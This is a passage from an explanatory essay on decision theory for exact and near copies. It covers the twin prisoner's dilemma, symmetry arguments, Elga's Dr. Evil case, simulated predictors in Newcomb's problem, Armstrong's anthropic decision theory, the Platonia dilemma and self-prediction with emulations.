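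The two sides disagree less if Ruth can choose before the scan. A resolution to cooperate on Sunday evening will help cause what both women do on Monday, so a causal theorist has good reason to make one. A resolution made after the scan affects only the woman who makes it. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point about a program that will play against an exact copy of itself. Its designers should write it to cooperate if it hasn't been copied yet, but if the copy already exists and they can alter only one of the two, they should make that one defect.

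A causal theorist who resolves on Sunday to cooperate has the same difficulty as someone trying to win the million dollars in the toxin puzzle. She can foresee that on Monday she will think it better to defect, and if she breaks the resolution, so will her copy. She might commit herself in another way, such as by asking the technicians to disconnect the "defect" button in both rooms.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that causal decision theory tells people to stop following it when they get the chance. They report that Burgess and Joyce accept this consequence and think it rational to want one thing beforehand and do another when the time comes. Levy similarly held that, in the toxin puzzle, it can be rational to adopt a plan and irrational to carry it out. This defence is consistent, but a causal theorist who relies on it has to admit that, before the scan, she would pay to be made to follow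 a different theory.

### Must two rational people choose alike?

Hofstadter's argument applies to any two people who reason well, not just to copies. Philosophers such as Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green call this kind of argument a symmetry argument. It goes as follows.

1. Both players are rational, have the same information and face the same choice.
2. Reason gives one answer to that choice.
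3. So both players will cooperate or both will defect.
4. Each player does better if both cooperate than if both defect.
5. So it is rational to cooperate.

If there is an error in the argument, it comes between the fourth step and the fifth. The first three steps show that both players will give the rational answer, whatever it is. If that answer is to defect, both will defect, and they will still be behaving symmetrically. The conclusion also requires that if one player cooperated, the other would too. But if it is rational to defect, a player who cooperated would be making a mistake, and the argument doesn't show that the other player would make the same one.

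The economist Ken Binmore has criticised this argument for decades. *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* describes him as a leading defender of the view that it is rational to maximise one's own utility. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says the supposed proofs that rational players will cooperate are "fallacious". Elsewhere he calls the claim that "we must choose alike" the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players will make the same choice, but argues that to find the rational choice, each must compare all four outcomes, including those that will not happen. That comparison favours defecting. Binmore thinks that two people who could not choose differently would be playing a one-player game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

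His objection is convincing when the players are strangers whose only link is that both are rational, but Ruth and her exact copy have a stronger link. If Ruth makes a mistake in her reasoning on Monday, her copy makes the same mistake and reaches the same answer. Lewis notes that two players can be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. So Ruth and her copy will match whichever answer is rational.

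The game can still count as a prisoner's dilemma, because the copies have separate bank accounts and each wants to fill her own. Lewis considers his version, which has the same payoffs, a typical case, and he allows for partners who are certain to decide alike. Ruth would still have to press one of the buttons even if Binmore defined the term more narrowly.

Binmore also doubts that people who cooperate in experiments are following a symmetry argument. Slightly more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but most defect after about ten rounds against changing opponents. He thinks beginners follow social norms from everyday life, where they usually meet the same people again and cheats can expect punishment, and that they stop as they learn that the laboratory is different. But beginners who cooperated because they expected others to think as they did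 might also stop once they found that many didn't. So we can't learn much from these experiments about whether people would cooperate with a real copy.

### Why a high rate of agreement may tell Ruth nothing

With a near copy, the evidential argument for cooperating depends on how much Ruth can infer about the copy's choice from her own. She may be able to infer much more in one case than in another, even if she and the copy agree equally often in both.

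Suppose that each woman cooperates with probability q, and that once q is fixed, their choices are independent. If Ruth knows that q is 0.99, the two women are like the strangers offered a banknote. They agree 98 per cent of the time, even though neither choice depends on the other. If Ruth happens to press "defect", she learns nothing about her copy's choice, so she should remain 99 per cent sure that her copy cooperates.

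Now suppose that a test has shown q to be either 0.99 or 0.01, and that the technicians have lost the result. Ruth thinks the two values equally likely, so before she chooses she gives her copy a 50 per cent chance of cooperating. If she then cooperates, q is very probably 0.99. The copy's chance of cooperating rises to

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

If she defects, it falls to 0.0198. The women again agree 98 per cent of the time, but now each woman's choice is strong evidence of the other's. An evidential theorist gives opposite advice in the two cases.

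| What Ruth faces | Copy cooperates if Ruth does | Copy cooperates if Ruth defects | Agreement | Evidential value of cooperating | Evidential value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy, q known to be 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9802 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Near copy, q equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.9802 | 0.0198 | 0.9802 | $980,200 | $20,800 |
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

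An evidential theorist cooperates when the figure in the second column exceeds the figure in the third by more than 0.001. This is equivalent to Lewis's test, in which the average of the two probabilities of a match, one for each choice, must exceed 0.5005. When Ruth knows that q is 0.99, her copy matches her with probability 0.99 if she cooperates but only 0.01 if she defects, so the average is 0.5, just below the threshold. It would be a mistake for her to use the 98 per cent agreement rate as p in the simple formula, because that formula assumes a match is equally likely whichever button she presses.

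A high agreement rate in a trial therefore does not show that Ruth has an evidential reason to cooperate. If technicians ran a thousand pairs of her near copies and 98 per cent of the pairs agreed, she would also need to know which choice they agreed on. If she knew that nearly all of them had cooperated, she would learn almost nothing more about her copy from her own choice.

### If Ruth already knows what she has resolved

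The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory against a well-known objection, the smoking lesion problem, by pointing out that people usually know something about their own inclinations before they act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1 per cent of the time. The person deciding values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. Since smoking is evidence of the lesion, evidential theorists apparently have to refrain, even though refraining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

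Eells replied that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Someone who feels the desire, or "tickle", already has evidence that she has the lesion. Among people with the same desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who refrain, so she may as well smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it also leads evidential theorists to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

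Suppose that on Sunday Ruth resolved to cooperate. Her resolution is a common cause of what she and her copy do, just as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem causes both smoking and cancer. Ruth remembers making the resolution. If she also knows exactly how likely she is to keep it, her act tells her nothing more about what a near copy will do, provided that random noise affects the two of them independently. An evidential theorist would then defect. If all evidential theorists in her position can foresee this, they can't expect such a resolution to last, which is the same difficulty the causal theorist had.

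The defence requires a lot of self-knowledge, however. Ruth remembers the resolution, but she may not know how firm it is until the money is in front of her. Let m be her average estimate of q and v the variance of her estimate, which measures how unsure she is. The probability that her copy cooperates is then higher if Ruth cooperates than if she defects, and the difference is

v / (m × (1 − m)).

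Suppose Ruth thinks q is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.99. Her copy's chance of cooperating is then about 0.947 if she cooperates and 0.908 if she defects. That difference of 0.039 is worth $39,000 to her, far more than the $1,000 she would get by defecting. With the same average, an evidential theorist in Ruth's position would defect only if the standard deviation of her uncertainty about q were less than about 0.7 percentage points. Few people know their own strength of will that precisely. If she had less to gain from her copy's cooperation, she could defect with a less precise estimate.

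With an exact copy, knowing how firm the resolution is does not help. Any stray thought that makes Ruth give in at the last moment makes her copy give in too. As long as Ruth is at all unsure what she will do, her act still settles what she should believe about her copy. If she were completely certain that she would cooperate, defecting would have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that evidential theorists cannot calculate what to expect given such an act, so she could not compare cooperating with defecting.

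Evidential theorists' advice can therefore depend on what they already expect themselves to do. Yudkowsky and Soares show how badly this can go wrong in a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the person do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so an evidential theorist takes the $1. Something similar could happen to Ruth and a near copy. If each would almost certainly defect unless a rare accident intervened, Ruth's cooperating would be a sign of an accident in her own room, but would give her no reason to expect one in the copy's room.

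Functional theorists do not have this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who is almost certain that she is disposed to take one box, and that the opaque box is therefore full. They say she should not take both, because she must ask what the predictor would have done if her decision function had a different output. Ruth can reason the same way even if she knows that each woman will cooperate 99 times in 100, provided this is because they share a function and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of slipping. If the function's output were "defect", both would nearly always defect, so cooperating is worth about $990,000 to her and defecting about $11,000.

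Evidential theorists face a second problem, which the tickle defence cannot solve. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rumour that someone's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter explains all this. Once she has the letter, paying is perfect evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential theorist pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Causal and functional theorists refuse. Knowing her own desires does not help the evidential theorist, because the link between paying and having no termites comes from the predictor's rule.

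Functional theorists thus get the million from an exact copy and keep their $1,000 when the letter comes. However, they have to imagine something logically impossible. A function has only one output for a given input, so if Ruth's function in fact outputs "cooperate", it could no more have output "defect" than 6288 + 1048 could have a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, but reply that mathematicians still reason about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false. They also admit that nobody knows how to tell from observation which events depend on a function's output, and consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

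The gap matters most for near copies. If the scan has made Ruth's copy slightly more afraid of ending up with nothing, we could say that the two women carry out the same function with different inputs, or that they carry out two functions that usually give the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imperfections weaken the dependence between the choices without removing it, but they give no rule for measuring what remains. With $1,000,000 at stake against $1,000, Ruth needs very little dependence to have a reason to cooperate. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs she would need much more, and a functional theorist could not yet tell her whether she had enough.

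## What if I cannot tell which copy I am, or the copies need to act differently?

Ruth's two buttons paid the same whether she was the original or the copy, so she didn't need to know which she was. If the two women stood to gain or lose different things, she would have to consider which of them she might be. A person can know everything that is happening to both the original and the copy without knowing which one she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty.

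### Should Dr. Evil surrender?

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, writes to tell him that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is reading the same message, and his experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

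Dr. Evil does not care what happens to duplicates. Before the message came, he might have planned to ignore any such threat, since he would still be Dr. Evil and only Dup would be tortured. Elga argues that he can't reason this way once he has read it. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but so does Dup, so the memory doesn't show which of them he is. He should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

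Elga's general principle is that a person should give equal probability to any two positions that are in the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. Because the principle applies only within one world, you don't have to think it 50 per cent likely that you are a brain in a vat. That would be a different possible world, which you may reasonably consider very improbable. Dr. Evil can't dismiss the possibility that he is Dup on these grounds, because he knows that his world contains both men.

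### Why exactly half?

To defend the equal split, Elga describes a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but the toss has no effect on the copying. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Let a be the probability that a man in this state should give to being Al. Two of the four possibilities then have these probabilities:

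heads, and he is Al: 0.1 × a

tails, and he is the duplicate: 0.9 × (1 − a)

Now change the story so that only one of them wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al into a coma. Whoever wakes knows that one of the two possibilities above is true, so the probability he should give to heads is

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

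Elga thinks Al should still give heads a probability of 0.1. Al knew the night before that somebody would wake up feeling exactly like this, however the coin landed, so waking up gives him no evidence about the coin. The formula gives 0.1 only if a is one half. If Al instead trusted his memories and was 99 per cent sure of being Al, he would wake up about 92 per cent sure that the coin had landed heads. He would be relieved to have escaped the coma, even though the man who wakes up with that relief is the duplicate nine times out of ten.

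In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that Elga treats ignorance as if it were knowledge of the odds. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone who wonders whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century has no such basis for a precise number. Weatherson thinks that a person who doesn't know which copy he is has a similar problem to the person wondering about the attack. He must treat the two possibilities alike because they are symmetric, but he can do that by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

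Weatherson also disputes the coma step with an example. Mack bets on a horse race by rolling a fair die and backing the horse with that number. Jane knows his method but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her estimate that the die landed on 2 was exactly one in six, but it may now become as vague as her estimate that horse 2 won. Similarly, when Al wakes, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his firm estimate of 10 per cent for heads may become vague too. The step may also be circular, because it assumes that he learns nothing about the coin by waking, which is true only if he was already equally likely to be either man.

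Assigning equal probabilities causes another problem when there are infinitely many copies. Weatherson imagines Morgan, who learns that Dr. Evil has made an infinite series of copies of her and numbered them. If every number is equally likely to be hers, each must have a probability of zero. These probabilities add up to zero, even though she is certain to have one of the numbers. Probability theory normally rules this out, although a few theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, have allowed it.

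Weatherson's objection threatens the exact figure more than the advice to surrender. Let p be the probability that the reader of the message is Dup, T the badness of torture and L the badness, for Dr. Evil, of giving up his plans. Surrendering saves him from torture if he is Dup and costs him his plans if he is not, so it is better when

p × T > (1 − p) × L.

If p is 0.5, he should surrender if torture would be worse than giving up his plans. If p is 0.2, torture would have to be more than four times as bad as giving them up, which it may well be. He would have no clear reason to surrender only if his range for p stretched almost down to zero.

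The Force cannot reach the real Dr. Evil, but if Dup gives in to protect himself, so does Dr. Evil, and the Earth survives. This works only if neither has any clue about which one he is. If Dup dropped a pen and it fell as fast as it would on Earth, he would know that he was in the replica. Dr. Evil would know that he was safe if his pen fell slowly.

Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion, because it means that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as himself, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. When he read the message, he would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. Remembering that he had built the vats wouldn't reassure him that he was the original, since all the brains would have the same memory. The Force could respond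 with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

### What if the predictor has simulated me?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may forecast the choice by running a copy of the person who is about to choose. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), the predictor scans Ruth in an examination room, simulates her thoughts faster than real time, and fills the opaque box according to what the simulated Ruth does. The real Ruth then enters the room with the boxes. Each Ruth sees two boxes and remembers the examination, and neither can tell whether she is real.

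If Ruth is the simulation, the box is still empty when she chooses, and her choice causes the predictor to put the million in or leave it out. A causal theorist can therefore have a reason to take one box without believing that anyone can affect the past. Neal notes that he, Aaronson and others had suggested this before. For the forecast to be reliable, the simulated Ruth must not be able to find out that she is a simulation. If she saw a sign on her wall saying so, she could take one box to help the real Ruth, who would see no such sign and could take both, making the forecast wrong.

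Suppose that both women care only about how much money the real Ruth gets. Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be either of them, and expects the other to take one box with a probability of 99 per cent. For a causal theorist, the real Ruth's expected winnings are then:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| If she is the simulation | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| If she is real | $990,000 | $991,000 |
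| Average | $995,005 | $495,505 |

Taking one box is better by $499,500. Neal reaches the same figure more directly. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, which averages to a gain of $499,500. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this figure for a causal theorist, but for an evidential theorist the advantage of one box is $999,000 multiplied by that accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, that is almost twice the causal theorist's figure, because the evidential theorist also takes her choice as a sign that the other woman will do the same.

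The advice changes if each woman wants money only for herself. The simulated Ruth gets nothing whatever she chooses, because the predictor will end the simulation as soon as she has chosen. Suppose Ruth is 99 per cent sure that the other woman will take both boxes. If Ruth is real, a causal theorist values one box at $10,000 and both at $11,000. Since she is equally likely to be the simulation and get nothing, these values halve to $5,000 and $5,500. She therefore takes both boxes, and would do so whatever she expected the other woman to do.

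Neal finds such selfishness bizarre, because the simulated Ruth's thoughts are nearly identical to the real Ruth's and she is never sure that she isn't the real one. He also doubts that it is coherent to care only about "me", since I change from minute to minute and still care about my future. However, a decision theory is normally supposed to advise people with any goals, even selfish ones, and Shulman's example of a woman about to become two people suggests that each successor might well care only about herself. A causal theorist would take one box even if the simulated Ruth cared only slightly about the real one, as long as she valued a dollar in the real Ruth's pocket at more than a tenth of a cent in her own.

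In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the possibility of being a simulation gives a causal theorist no reason to cooperate if each woman wants money only for herself. Whichever woman Ruth is, pressing "defect" gives her an extra $1,000 and has no effect on what the other presses. Ruth might also know which woman she is, because she has a blue hat and her copy has a red one, and still have good evidence that they will choose alike.

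It also leaves out predictors who do not use simulations. They might go by people's genes or education, or by how similar people have chosen before. Neal agrees that a person facing such a predictor can't be the simulation, and thinks she should take both boxes. He imagines a town whose Norwegian and Italian families tend to choose differently, so that a predictor who knows people's church membership or bowling scores might be right 80 per cent of the time. People's upbringing then affects both their choice and the forecast, but choosing one box does not put money in it. Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating people's thoughts in detail, since a choice may depend on whether a memory comes back or a pencil breaks. If he is right, the chooser may be a simulation in the same cases where taking one box seems most obviously sensible.

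Consciousness matters to whether Ruth can tell that she is real, though it made no difference to whether a copy would choose as she does. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. If simulations had no experiences, Ruth could infer from her own experiences that she was real. Neal thinks a causal theorist should take both boxes in that case.

Running more than one simulation changes the advice slightly. Suppose the predictor runs three and goes by the majority, and all four women care about the real Ruth's winnings. If they all take one box, she gets $1,000,000. But one simulation can take both boxes without changing the majority, so each woman can take both with a small probability at little risk to the $1,000,000. Neal calculates that the best probability is about 1 in 6,000, which raises the real Ruth's expected winnings by eight cents. The gain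 is trivial, but it shows that copies can do better by choosing at random, and so sometimes differently, than by always making the same choice.

### When the choice affects how many copies there are

Dr. Evil could work out how likely he was to be Dup before deciding what to do, but sometimes the two questions can't be separated. In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a selfish person sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer runs a thousand identical copies of her, who face what looks like the same choice. The original gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for pressing "not sim". A copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim", and her choice creates no more copies.

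Whether she is the original or a copy, "sim" pays her a dollar more than "not sim", so a causal theorist presses it. But suppose everyone in her position presses the same button. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets $9. If she presses "sim", she could be the original, who gets $10, or any of 1,000 copies, who each get $2. Her average is then about $2.01, so an evidential theorist presses "not sim".

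One commenter objected that avoiding "sim" for this reason would be like erasing the evidence for global warming, which would make people expect fewer disasters without preventing any. The original would have had $10 instead of $9 if she had pressed "sim", but a person who has pressed it should expect to have only $2.

### Armstrong's linked decisions

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes a way to choose without first working out which copy you are likely to be. He treats the copies' decisions as linked, meaning that only some combinations of their choices are possible, and picks the possible combination that is best by the copies' own values.

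In one of his cases, a laboratory creates one woman if a fair coin lands heads, and two identical women in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. A machine offers every woman a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She has to decide how much to pay for it without knowing how the coin landed or whether there is another woman.

Philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to tails. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair and the laboratory would have created at least one woman whichever way it landed. Others say 2/3, because two of the three positions she could be in occur only if the coin lands tails. Armstrong doesn't take sides, and uses only the fair coin, the women's values and the fact that identical women will either all buy at a given price or all refuse.

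Let the price be x pounds. If the coin landed heads, one woman loses x. If it landed tails, two women each gain 1 − x. If the women want the largest total for everyone, the expected value of buying is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If they care about the average for each woman who exists, it is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x,

and they should buy only below 50 pence. The evidence is the same in both cases, and so is the link between their decisions. The price differs because they value one another's gains differently.

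How much a selfish woman should pay depends on whom she counts as herself. After heads, the laboratory could have made either of two identical women. If she cares only about the particular woman she is, and not about the one who might have existed instead, she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she cares about whichever of them would have existed after heads, she should pay up to 50 pence.

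Betting behaviour therefore can't settle whether the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3. A woman will pay up to two thirds of a pound if she thinks it is 1/2 and counts both linked purchases, or if she thinks it is 2/3 and counts only her own.

Armstrong extends the idea to people who are not identical. Under his theory, a person should accept a link with anyone else who would accept it, provided that the link comes true if both believe in it. For example, if Ruth and her copy both believe they will press the same button, each presses "cooperate" and the belief is true. If both believe they will press opposite buttons, each expects $1,001,000 from defecting and nothing from cooperating, so both press "defect" and the belief is false.

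This condition also applies to near copies. Suppose each of the women with coupons has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5 pence more. According to Armstrong, they can still assume they will make the same choice at prices below about 67 pence, where both buy, and above about 72 pence, where neither does. Between those prices they can't assume this, because if they did, one might like the colour and buy while the other didn't.

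A causal theorist may object that the link assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, since neither woman's choice causes the other's. Armstrong anticipates this and replies that causal theorists can be seen as accepting a link of their own, that the other person will choose as if the two decisions were independent. He doesn't claim that his theory is ideal for people who differ. They may disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating, and he leaves open how they should settle that.

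### When matching is the problem

Some tasks require copies to do different things. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games in which a person and her exact copy each choose heads or tails without communicating. In the first game, they win if they match. They always match, even if they choose heads only because it comes first in the alphabet. In the second, they win only if they differ, so they always lose. Two strangers choosing at random would win either game half the time.

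The two games are the same game with one player's labels swapped. If a technician printed "heads" on the tails side of the copy's coin, two women who both chose "heads" would lose the first game and win the second. Being alike makes them respond in the same way to the same labels, but whether that helps depends on how their options are labelled.

Computer scientists met this problem when they designed networks in which one processor has to take charge, for example to decide which may send data next. They call choosing that processor leader election. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identical deterministic processors in symmetric positions cannot be sure of electing a leader. Suppose the processors form a ring, run the same program, start in the same state and have no serial numbers. In the first round they all send the same messages to their neighbours, so they all receive the same messages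 and move to the same next state. This repeats in every later round, for the same reason that exact copies stay alike. If one processor declares itself leader, they all do. Small differences in timing might break the tie by luck, but no program can depend on them.

Unlike Ruth and her copy at the buttons, the processors can exchange as many messages as they like, but this does not help. If Ruth could telephone her copy and said "You go first", she would hear her copy say "You go first" at the same moment.

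The result depends on the network being symmetric. If three processors stand in a line, the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one each, so the program can make the processor with two neighbours the leader.

### Three ways to break the tie

One solution is private randomness. Ruth and her copy could each toss a coin ten times, write the results as a string of ones and zeros, and read them out over the telephone. Whoever has the larger number goes first. The chance of a tie is 1 in 1,024, and after a tie they can toss again. The coins must be independent, so simulated coins in identical rooms would not work. The women also need the telephone, because if each just chose once at random with the same odds, their choices would differ at most half the time.

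A visible label works better. With the blue and red hats, the rule "blue goes first" settles the matter at once. The women also need to think of the same rule. Because they share a past and habits of thought, they will probably choose the same colour to go first, whereas two strangers might not. The proof no longer guarantees this, since the hats give the women different inputs, but a hat is unlikely to change how someone thinks about colours.

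Ruth could also make a plan before the scan that gives each role a different action, such as "the original goes first". Both women would then remember the plan, so they would not each have to come up with it. But the plan is useless if neither can tell which she is, because each would have to guess, and both would guess the same. On Sunday evening, Ruth could ask the technicians to put a card marked 1 in the real bedroom and a card marked 2 in the simulated one, so that each woman could tell which she is.

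The cards would do harm in other cases. If Dr. Evil and Dup had them, Dr. Evil would know that nobody could torture him. A card in the simulated Ruth's room would ruin the predictor's forecast just as a sign on the wall would.

### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter described a version with twenty people in *Scientific American* in June 1983, and called it the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire tells them that if exactly one of them sends him a telegram by noon the next day, he will give that person a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. They may not communicate with each other.

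If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, either all of them send a telegram or none does, and both outcomes lose. Hofstadter's superrational players therefore choose at random. If each sends a telegram with probability p, the probability that exactly one of them does so is

20 × p × (1 − p)^19.

The chance that exactly one of the twenty players sends a telegram is highest when each sends one with probability 1/20, so each could roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only on a 1. Exactly one player then sends a telegram with probability 0.95^19, or about 38 per cent. Nobody sends one about 36 per cent of the time, and two or more players do about 26 per cent of the time. Before rolling, each player has just under a 2 per cent chance of winning the billion. If the trillionaire had handed out numbered badges and everyone knew that number 1 should send the telegram, somebody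 would be certain to win.

Randomising raises the same dispute as the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player is sure the other nineteen will roll their dice. If she sends a telegram whatever her own die shows, she has a 38 per cent chance of winning a billion dollars, and if she stays silent she has none. A selfish causal theorist therefore sends one, but if all twenty players are selfish causal theorists, they all send telegrams and nobody wins. The die helps only players who treat their twenty decisions as linked and ask what probability would be best for all of them to use.

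The conflict disappears if the players would be equally happy for any of them to win, because even a causal theorist then has no reason to ignore her die. When the other nineteen use their dice, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 38 per cent whether the last player sends one (0.95^19) or stays silent (19 × 0.05 × 0.95^18).

*Scientific American* also ran a real contest of this kind, with a prize of a million dollars divided by the total number of entries. Readers could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries on a postcard. A superrational reader would roll an imaginary die with as many sides as there were likely to be entrants, and enter once only if it landed on 1. With luck, a single postcard would arrive and its sender would win the whole million. Many readers instead wrote enormous numbers, and several chose a googolplex, which is 1 followed by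 a googol of zeros. The prize shrank to a tiny fraction of a cent, and the magazine couldn't work out who had won it.

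## Can a copy run in advance tell me what I will choose?

A copy that chooses before the original does could serve as a forecast. Suppose Ruth wants to know at midnight on Sunday whether she will keep her resolution the next morning. The technicians scan her and run the emulation at a hundred times normal speed. It lives through the nine hours before the telephone call in about five and a half minutes, hears the offer and answers. If all goes well, the technicians know by ten past midnight what Ruth will say at nine.

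In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that people who were themselves software could use copies in a similar way. Someone curious about meditation could have a sped-up copy practise it for several years, and take it up herself only if she liked the results. She could also have copies hear the same argument from speakers of different apparent race or gender, then compare their conclusions to see how biased she is. Most of these copies would show her what an option leads to, not which option she will choose, so they needn't match her exactly. Forecasting one particular answer on the telephone requires a closer match.

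### What the forecast needs

The copy has to receive the same inputs as Ruth. Running it on a fast computer does not provide them, because at midnight the lorry has not yet passed and the caller has not yet spoken. The technicians must predict what will reach Ruth from outside, arrange it themselves, or emulate the caller too. Forecasting is easiest when the person is already an emulation in a closed simulated world, because the technicians can then copy the whole world and run the copy faster.

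The copy must also not learn that it is a copy, which is difficult if Ruth has asked to see the forecast before the call. The copy remembers asking, so if nobody has brought a forecast by half past eight, it can work out that it is the copy being used to make one. The technicians can avoid this by agreeing with Ruth beforehand to keep the forecast in a sealed envelope until the call is over. Neither Ruth nor the copy then expects to see it before the call, and if the copy is exact and its inputs are right, the forecast will match Ruth's choice.

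Running several near copies gives a better forecast than running one. If Ruth and each copy independently have a 70 per cent chance of refusing, a single copy will match her only 58 per cent of the time. If the technicians run a thousand copies and about 700 refuse, they will forecast a refusal and be right 70 per cent of the time. Running a million copies would not improve on that. Durham's Copies were easier to forecast because hundreds of reruns had all ended the same way.

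### What if Ruth hears the forecast?

If the technicians open the envelope at half past eight and tell Ruth that she will refuse, she receives an input that her copy did not. She may feel reassured and refuse, or resent being so predictable and accept.

Let h(a) be what Ruth does after hearing the announcement "you will choose a". The announcement is correct only if

h(a) = a.

Mathematicians call a value that a function leaves unchanged a fixed point. With two possible answers, Ruth's response to announcements must follow one of four patterns:

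| Ruth's character | If told she will accept | If told she will refuse | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set on refusing | Refuses | Refuses | "You will refuse" |
| Set on accepting | Accepts | Accepts | "You will accept" |
| Suggestible | Accepts | Refuses | Either |
| Contrarian | Refuses | Accepts | None |

If Ruth is suggestible, the technicians can make her choose either option by announcing that she will choose it. If she is a contrarian, any prediction they announce will be false because she will choose the other option.

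The answer in the envelope may also differ from the one the technicians can truthfully announce. Suppose Ruth would accept if nobody told her anything, but any talk of forecasts would remind her of Sunday's resolution and make her refuse. The copy hears no forecast and accepts, so the answer in the envelope is "you will accept." That is correct as long as Ruth doesn't hear it. If the technicians announce any forecast, she will refuse, so the only one they can truthfully announce is "you will refuse."

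Announcing a probability sometimes works where a definite announcement fails. Suppose the technicians tell Ruth the probability p that she will accept, and she is a mild contrarian who then accepts with probability 1 − p. They will be right if they announce 50 per cent. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon used similar reasoning to show that a pollster could publish a correct election forecast even if publishing it changed people's votes. If the response varies smoothly with the published figure, at least one figure will match the response it produces. But an abrupt response can make every figure wrong, as when Ruth always refuses if they announce 50 per cent or more and always accepts if they announce less.

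The technicians might try to include the announcement in the simulation, but then they must tell the copy what they are going to tell Ruth, which is what they are running the copy to find out. They could begin with a copy who hears nothing. If it refuses, they tell a second copy that it will refuse. A contrarian then accepts, so they tell a third copy that it will accept, and it refuses. However many copies they run, a contrarian never does what it was told it would do, whereas with any of the other three characters the announcement and the choice match by the third copy.

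Instead of running a series, the technicians can tell one copy that it will accept and another that it will refuse. From the two results, they can work out which row of the table describes Ruth. If she is a contrarian, they know she will do the opposite of what they announce. They can tell her she will refuse and write "she will accept" on a piece of paper she doesn't see, and the written prediction will be correct.

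### Does a contrarian refute determinism?

The technicians predict the contrarian correctly by keeping the prediction to themselves, which suggests that cases like this don't refute determinism. Some writers have concluded that they do. Takács argues that determinism contradicts itself, because a physical agent cannot predict itself.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A simple deterministic program could do this. An observer can easily predict the light when somebody else supplies the input. But a predictor who must feed in her own prediction will fail however much she knows, because her prediction is one of the causes of what she is trying to predict. To get it right, she would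 first have to predict her own prediction, then revise it to take that into account, and so on without end.

Ismael argues that even in a deterministic universe, nobody inside it can predict everything from the past. Past events fix a future event only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and on Ismael's account nobody inside the universe can establish that. According to relativity, some influences on tomorrow's events start too far away for any signal from them to have reached us today. Technicians who run a closed simulation have its complete state and control what enters it, so they can predict everything in it, provided they don't send their predictions in.

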